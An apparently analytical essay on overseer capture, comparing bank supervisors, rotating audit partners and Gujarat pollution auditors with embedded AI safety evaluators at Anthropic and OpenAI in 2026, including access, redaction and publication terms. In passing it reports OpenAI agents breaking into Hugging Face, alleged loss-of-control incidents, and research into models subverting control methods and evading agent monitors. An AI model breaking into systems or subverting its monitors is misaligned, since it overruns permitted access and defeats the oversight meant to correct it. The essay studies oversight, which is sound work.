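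The study examined the confidential CAMELS rating, which summarises a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal supervisors lowered the rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, who raised it more often. The gap was widest for management, probably the component that depends most on judgement. Banks also improved some balance-sheet figures as a federal examination approached, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in ratings.

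More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, and the government recovered less from the banks it had rescued there. Banks on which the two disagreed more were also more likely to get into severe difficulty later. These results are evidence against the idea that federal supervisors were simply too strict.

The study compares agencies rather than individual examiners, though advocates of rotation sometimes find it useful. A state examiner who replaced another would have had the same employer and the same worries. The results also suggest that alternation is a weak remedy. Supervision was significantly stricter before the law changed, when both supervisors oversaw the bank in every period, than when they took turns. Under alternation, the state could undo part of a federal downgrade at the next examination.

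Agarwal and colleagues found that concern for the local economy best explained why the states were more lenient, with local unemployment having the largest effect. State agencies also had less money and expertise. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, and they counted hopes of a job at a bank as corruption. In the 2012 version of their paper, they had attributed part of the differences between states to capture by the industry.

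A supervisor who spares a weak bank because it lends to half the town may think he is serving the public. He does help the town for a while, but a national insurance fund helps pay if the bank fails. Whether this is capture depends on whose interest counts, so Carpenter and Moss insist that critics define the public interest before alleging capture. An NRC resident inspector who lives near the plant could be similarly loyal to the town, even if she disliked the utility's staff.

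The sample leaves out the banks with the largest resident teams. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered state banks from 1996 to 2010 with assets below $10 billion and ratings of 3 or better, on a scale where 5 is the worst. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, said that including banks rated 4 or 5 did not change the results. However, a small bank that examiners visit every year or so is very different from Goldman Sachs, which has a resident team.

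### Compulsory rotation of audit partners

Company auditors provide a more direct test of a tour limit. Many countries require the audit partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit of a company's accounts, to hand the work to a colleague after a set number of years. In the United States, lead partners have been limited to five years since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The accounting firm can keep the client, so the successor has the same employer and inherits the same files, much as a new NRC resident does.

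The results are mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data on the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look, and also in the departing partner's last year. The departing partner presumably knew that a colleague would soon review the same accounts and might ask why he had accepted them.

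Chi and colleagues (2009) found little sign that making companies in Taiwan change audit partners improved their accounts. The accounts were no better than those of companies that did not have to change, and by some measures they were worse than the year before, under the old partner. A new partner who does not know the business may miss things the old one would have caught.

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used confidential inspection data from the US audit regulator. It found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little evidence that audits improved after rotation.

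Every partner in the American study expected to leave within five years, so the result does not prove that partners would remain independent without a limit. The limit may have kept quality from declining, or five years may be too short for a decline to begin. Researchers also have to judge audit quality indirectly, for example from unusual accounting adjustments or later corrections to the accounts. A partner's small concession to a client may never appear in either.

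The Chinese result suggests that a tour limit could improve reporting even before an inspector rotates out. An inspector who expects her successor to check the same records has a reason to report a late valve test herself. The effect is stronger if the successor is free to criticise her and the handover date is known in advance. An inspector who can stay for ten years will feel little of this pressure in her third year.

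### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence in this literature is about pay. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed these arrangements for some of the plants.

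In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' chimney measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, compared with 59 percent in the repeat measurements. Boredom might make auditors careless, but carelessness is unlikely to explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. A real reduction in emissions would have shown up in the repeat measurements.

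Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. The plants they audited then reduced their emissions. That reduction matters because more honest reports alone do little for the plants' neighbours.

Random assignment makes the experiment more convincing than the studies of repeat visits, but it tested several changes at once. An auditor could have become more honest because the plant no longer chose him, because the plant no longer paid his fee, or because someone might measure the chimney's emissions again the following week. The old system was also so corrupt that it left a lot of room for improvement, so a regulator whose inspectors are mostly honest should expect a smaller effect.

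Short and colleagues found a much smaller effect of pay in the factory audits they studied, which recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that the decision did not depend on the factory's record. The auditing company also had a reputation with global brands to protect, whereas Gujarat's auditors sold their reports to plants that wanted clean ones.

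Both results apply more directly to Boeing's unit members and banks' internal auditors than to residents, whose salaries come from the government. Paying such people from a common pool would be difficult because they are the host's employees. Repeating a random sample of their checks would be easier. The FAA's alternating weeks at Boeing come close to this, but its inspectors examine different aircraft rather than rechecking the same ones.

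### An illustration of the best tour length

A small model can show how an overseer's growing knowledge of the host might combine with a declining willingness to report. Its parameters are invented, so it is only an illustration.

Let an inspector's skill after *t* years be 1 − exp(−*t*/*a*), which rises quickly and then levels off. Let willingness to report be exp(−*t*/*b*), which starts at 1 and declines steadily. The yield of findings is the product of the two, so a yield of 1 would mean that the inspector at the plant was fully skilled and fully willing to report.

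With *a* = 1, an inspector has 63 percent of her eventual skill after one year and 86 percent after two. This roughly fits what NRC residents told GAO, that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a new plant. She loses about a tenth of her willingness each year with *b* = 10, and about a twentieth with *b* = 20.

If each inspector serves a tour of *T* years and a newcomer then replaces her, the average yearly yield is

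[*b*(1 − exp(−*T*/*b*)) − *c*(1 − exp(−*T*/*c*))] / *T*, where *c* = *ab*/(*a* + *b*).

The first term is what a fully skilled inspector would have reported over the tour. The second subtracts what she missed while she was still learning. With *a* = 1, the averages are:

| *b* | 3-year tour | 5-year tour | 7-year tour | 10-year tour | Best tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.35 | About 3.5 years |
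| 10 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 | About 5 years |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | About 7 years |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | About 10.5 years |

The best time to end an inspector's tour is when her current yield has fallen to the average for the whole tour. After that, keeping her another year is worse than starting again with a newcomer.

The curve is fairly flat near its top. If *b* is 20, any tour from five to ten years comes within about 3 percent of the best result. If *b* is 10, extending the tour from five years to seven reduces findings by about 3 percent, and extending it to ten reduces them by about 11 percent. An agency unsure whether to choose five years or seven therefore has little to lose by choosing wrongly, and should probably worry more about whether it can fill the post.

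A delay in filling the post also favours longer tours. If the post stays empty for six months after each departure, five-year and seven-year tours do equally well with *b* = 10, at 0.55. With *b* = 20, seven-year and ten-year tours are equal, at 0.66. This somewhat supports the NRC's argument about recruitment.

The best tour length still depends heavily on *b*, and each of the NRC's four limits is close to the best length for one row of the table. The agency's papers do not estimate *b*, so they cannot show which limit was right.

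The studies of repeat visits give only a rough estimate of *b*. If a second visit to a factory equaled a year of residence, the 4 percent fall that Short and colleagues found would imply a *b* of about 25 and a best tour of seven and a half years. Jin and Lee's restaurant figures would imply a *b* between 6 and 8 and a best tour of around four years. But a resident spends more time at her plant in a month than a restaurant inspector spends in one kitchen in years, so she might lose her independence faster. Her supervisor and her annual week at another site might slow the loss.

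The model's assumptions may also be wrong. Willingness could drop soon after arrival and then stay level, as the New York Fed supervisor who saw capture within three weeks implied. A tour limit would then achieve very little. Skill might also carry over from one plant to the next, so that moving an inspector would lose less of it than the model assumes. And if hosts relax once they know their inspector, as Siemsen suspects, the number of findings is the wrong thing to maximise, because even a lenient inspector would find plenty to report at a plant with more violations.

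## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of advanced AI, agreed to let outsiders work in their offices and assess the risks of their models. These outsiders are called embedded evaluators, and their access is close to an employee's. They work for nonprofits or private firms, not for a regulator as the examiners at large banks do. They negotiate contracts with each AI company, and the company chooses whom to admit.

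### The pledges of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would admit them too.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that an evaluator inside the company could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees. This access is meant to let the evaluator check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents to the public.

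Both companies also promised evaluators independence. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not specify how to carry it out. The companies and evaluators therefore had to agree between themselves on access, secrecy and publication.

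### What evaluators could see before

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. When it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it could test the model remotely over ten business days (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

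Some earlier projects went deeper. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise, published in March 2026, in which one of its staff tested some of the systems that monitor AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities.

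The limits of a short visit were clearest after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Researchers from METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the break-in but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. An evaluator with a permanent desk would have had more time to read the transcripts and might have noticed the gaps sooner.

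### Six people from METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

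Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture (internal design) of its models from outside evaluators. It fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share those details, after an internal check, when an evaluator's question is important enough, but the company judges whether the question is important.

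The six have signed confidentiality agreements. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing. That protects Anthropic's secrets but also leaves fewer people at METR who could notice if the team had accepted a weak explanation. NRC managers can check for this by touring a resident's plant themselves.

METR can publish its analysis of the level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that the two have defined in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction it considers excessive, without revealing what was redacted. In a later version of the Reuters story, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR says its report will describe the scope of its access and the limits on its work.

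The right to publish matters more to METR than to a regulator. An NRC inspector can record a violation and a bank supervisor can seek an enforcement order, whether or not the public hears about it. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on persuading the company in private or informing people outside it.

The two press accounts describe access and publication in detail, but neither mentions an end date for the team's work, a limit on how long one person may stay, or a rule on taking a job at Anthropic afterwards.

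### Three tiers

Most evaluators will not get METR's terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and by mid-October only METR was in the highest:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic chooses to give for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object publicly |
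| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

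Anthropic says it gives newer partners less access at first so that it can see whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. The concern about secrets is reasonable, since METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models in one incident and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

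But a probationary period also gives the company power over a newcomer's first report. If SecureBio found something embarrassing in the weapons chapter, it would need Anthropic's permission to publish it, and Anthropic would then decide whether SecureBio deserved better access. The company may never abuse this position, but readers of a first-tier report cannot tell whether the evaluator left anything out to get it approved.

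### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, almost a month before the METR announcement. Faculty is an AI business that the consulting firm Accenture had bought earlier in the year. It is to test Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and check their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

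Accenture is also an important customer of Anthropic's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's evaluations directly. It says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government, but defends the arrangement on the grounds that neither source exists yet.

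This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's standard, under which an evaluator should neither hold shares in the company it assesses nor depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a business reason to want Claude to do well, and its consultants use Anthropic's product. The $1 billion is planned investment in capacity, not a fee, so it does not measure how much Accenture stands to earn from Anthropic. Still, Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it, just as industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid their assessors before the experiment there.

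Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. In October, the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still being negotiated. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that donations fund it, from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. In August METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not obviously need an AI company's money to survive. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges in-kind help from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others, which have given it access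 to models and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who say that METR is not really independent of Anthropic. They object more to personal ties than to money, because METR grew out of the AI safety movement and Anthropic has close ties to it. This shared background does not show that METR has softened a finding, but replacing individual evaluators would do little to remove it if their successors came from the same movement.

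### The dispute over publication

Before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. One of these people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

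These replies leave much of Reuters' account unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and the right to redact "confidential information" is broad if the company decides what is confidential. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing such information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask partners for terms like these, and the contract may not reflect what either company later agreed with its embedded evaluators.

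The companies' main fear is that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having the company's own employees watch the embedded teams work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Employees might speak less frankly with an observer present. Some examiners at the New York Fed could talk to the bank only with their own manager present, but here the observer would come from the host company, which is worse for anyone who wants to report a problem without telling a superior. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

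Posting an evaluator to only one company poses less risk to her independence, but she would not be able to compare companies, as bank supervisors do in horizontal examinations. An evaluator who knows only Anthropic's safety tests has a harder time judging whether another company would consider them adequate. An organisation such as METR can partly solve this by sending different people to different companies, but only if they are allowed to discuss what they have seen.

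More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, have signed a public letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions for this work. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Retaliation can take forms other than a lawsuit. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

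The Hugging Face investigation gives some evidence of that drawback. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that a wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI did not need to threaten them for this to happen. Because they disclosed the effect, readers can allow for it, which most overseers in the banking cases did not make possible.

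### What Anthropic redacted in November

Two METR reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November, show how a right to redact works in practice. They came from a separate project that began well before the embedding arrangement, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR reviewed internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers.

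The project lasted 11 weeks and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, which is that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, though people are not very good at judging this.

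METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice about redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

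McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would hurt Anthropic commercially and show competitors how to go faster, which would add to the danger METR was worried about. The safety argument has some force here, but it also matched Anthropic's commercial interest when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which motive decided any particular redaction.

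According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who see only the conclusion must trust that METR chose among them fairly, and cannot tell whether it favored its host. In September, Cotra had warned of this general problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to simply verify a company's claims, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to test. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot use it to work out a good standard.

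METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own task and terms. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, what employees may tell assessors, when assessors may publish, and how the company settles disputes with them.

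Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months. The team will look for signs that models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on these questions before.

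Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and similar faults in its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited written reasoning. They can ask for more, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and office space.

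METR has a narrower task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not yet settled its scope.

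Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct undesired behaviour. This work is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping a company debug its models may well make them safer, but it is a different job from telling the public whether they are safe.

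The three arrangements with the fullest published terms differ most in how far the evaluators can look beyond what the host has selected:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date in press accounts | Four months | Six weeks |
| Employees they can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Those OpenAI has approved | Those OpenAI has approved |
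| What they can publish | Analysis of risk, incidents and company practices | Two reports on agreed questions | A report on released models only |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| How they can object | Dispute a redaction in public | Explain how redactions affect the conclusions | State that restrictions affected the conclusions |

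OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. It can still withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Those reasons are legitimate, but an outsider who has not seen the information cannot easily tell when OpenAI is using one of them as an excuse.

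Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A rule like this would have prevented METR from publishing much of what it found at Anthropic in November, because the models behind the acceleration were unreleased. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also complain about access or redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is part of the foundation, not a public authority.

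### Approved staff and no Slack

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers quickly objected that the pilots fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

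Apollo has the tightest rules on conversation. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, but Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

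Formal confirmation is useful because an employee may repeat a rumour or misremember a test. But safety directors in the mines Braithwaite studied confided in inspectors because head office would not act. An OpenAI engineer in the same position could not do so without the company learning of the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

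OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is hard to avoid when the work involves valuable secrets. It would be more troubling if OpenAI used screening to exclude a known critic, as Southwest Airlines tried to do with Boutris. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an assessment is not truly independent if the company has the final say over so much of it.

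Mowshowitz is more favourable. He thinks the four organisations are credible and their questions worth asking, and he welcomes the pilots as a first step. His main objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's chief job. He also notes that OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord but does not mention Altman's more demanding pledge.

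### The dismissed researchers

The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to Mowshowitz, they had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

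The three researchers say the new programme's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

Balesni's description of the negotiations fits the terms that OpenAI and its assessors later published. Still, people who have just lost their jobs have reason to think badly of their former employer, and confidentiality rules would mean little if a company never enforced them. Whoever was right, an employee who has seen three people lose their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably be careful about what she tells an evaluator, even one OpenAI has approved.

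California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the pilots. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, including the attack on Hugging Face. A state can ask a court to make OpenAI hand over documents, but if OpenAI refuses the assessors' request for more access, they can only report the refusal.

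## Would long-term observers in AI labs side with their hosts?

METR's team had been at Anthropic for about a month when OpenAI announced its own pilots. A month is too short to show whether evaluators grow lenient inside an AI lab. For now, forecasts have to rely on what the evaluators bring with them, what they depend on, and how outsiders have behaved in similar posts.

### Former colleagues

Ruth Pell, the invented inspector at the chemical works, began saying "we" to mean the works in her second year there. Some AI evaluators have known people at the labs for much longer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. Chris Painter, METR's president, did part-time contract work with her there. People also move from evaluators to labs. Fabien Roger left Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, and later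 joined Anthropic.

None of these moves shows that anyone has been lenient, but they mean that an embedded evaluator may have to review a report by a former colleague, who may also become a colleague again. In an undated forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that those companies' pay was "skyrocketing". METR's staff therefore know that a lab might hire them, even if nobody at the lab says so.

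METR also helped to invent the kind of safety policy it now assesses. METR says that it prototyped an approach in which developers plan their safeguards around measurements of what their models can do, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR was still helping companies to develop these policies. An evaluator may be reluctant to conclude that a policy she helped to design is failing. But she also knows what the policy was meant to require, and METR did challenge Anthropic over its warning threshold in November.

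Shared beliefs are also different from loyalty to a company. METR exists because its staff think humanity could lose control of advanced AI, which gives them a reason to be strict with careless developers. An evaluator with that view is more likely to identify with the lab's safety researchers than with its sales managers. The safety researchers may even hope that she will criticise the managers. But they do much of the work she has come to check, and she may find it harder to criticise them than to criticise a manager who wants to release a model early.

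### Access without settled rules

A lab can withdraw an evaluator's access, but a nuclear plant can't send its resident inspector away for being strict. METR and Redwood have admitted that they worried about deterring other developers when they edited their Hugging Face report. An embedded team would lose more than a visiting one, including its desks, its contacts and the benefit of the months spent learning how the company works.

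Few rules specify how much access an evaluator should have or what she should conclude. Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, but meeting that standard does not settle how dangerous a model may be.

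At Davis-Besse, the limit on leakage from unknown sources was one gallon a minute, and an inspector could compare the plant's readings with it. AI evaluators have no comparable limit for how unlikely a catastrophe must be. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 acting against its developer's wishes was "very low but not negligible". A stricter reviewer could have left out "very" on the same evidence. If an evaluator's judgement drifted by that much over two years at Anthropic, neither she nor her readers would have a rule for detecting it.

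She also needs the host's help to understand what she is judging. Its engineers know why they changed a training run and which test results they distrust, and Anthropic normally withholds the internal design of its models even from METR. She may also need AI to read the records, as METR and Redwood used it to read the Hugging Face transcripts. If she used the host's own model, a fault in it could affect both the conduct she was investigating and her reading of it. A rival's model would avoid this problem, but the host may not want it to read confidential files.

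### Why evaluators might stay independent

To avoid the most obvious form of dependence, METR takes no funding from AI companies and now forbids donations from employees of the leading ones. When Barnes wrote her post, METR was still open to donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, up to half its funding. She acknowledged then that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and cited its free use of models as another example.

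METR also has a strong interest in protecting its reputation. Governments and donors support it because they expect it to criticise a lab when necessary. If it approved a model that later caused a disaster, and the warning signs were found in its files, they would have little reason to trust it again. METR can also publish under its own name, which lets other researchers challenge its reasoning, whereas a bank examiner's leniency usually stays confidential.

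However, leniency hurts an evaluator's reputation only if somebody discovers it, and redactions make discovery harder. METR also needs a good reputation with the labs, which want evaluators who can keep a secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR trains new staff with mock questioning and praises employees who handle confidential information carefully. METR tells staff not to comment on a lab on the basis of non-public information. They may say that a lab's policy lacks a component METR recommends, but should leave sweeping statements, such as that no lab can do a certain task, to official communications.

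METR shares what it knows about an unreleased model only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model by an animal codename. These precautions are sensible, and without them METR would probably get less access. But they also mean that an evaluator who is uneasy about her team's official verdict has few people she can tell.

### METR's criticism of the February report

METR's published work gives some evidence of how it treats a company it knows well. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. In May, METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

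Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for the tests to rule out dangerous abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent.

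Five employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted people whose answers implied more risk, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one, which METR (2026) called a significant issue. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent, some after a follow-up, and one did not say.

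METR also thought the wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do. According to the survey's introduction, Anthropic would use it for "ruling out" a higher level of risk, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's earlier experiments with programmers had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Ruling out full automation was also not enough, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI carried out all the experiments while humans chose the direction of research.

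This is detailed criticism of a company with which METR had worked closely, and part of it depended on that relationship, because METR learned about the missing answer through correspondence with Anthropic. A reviewer who had come to identify with Anthropic could have let it correct the sentence quietly. METR published the error, even though the terms at the time allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. Braithwaite's friendly inspectors worked in a similar way.

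METR also published two versions of its review. The second took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and dropped one significant issue and one minor one. An appendix explains the changes, and METR advised readers to use the original. Readers can therefore see which criticisms METR dropped and why, whereas GAO could not do the same at OCC because examiners had deleted drafts.

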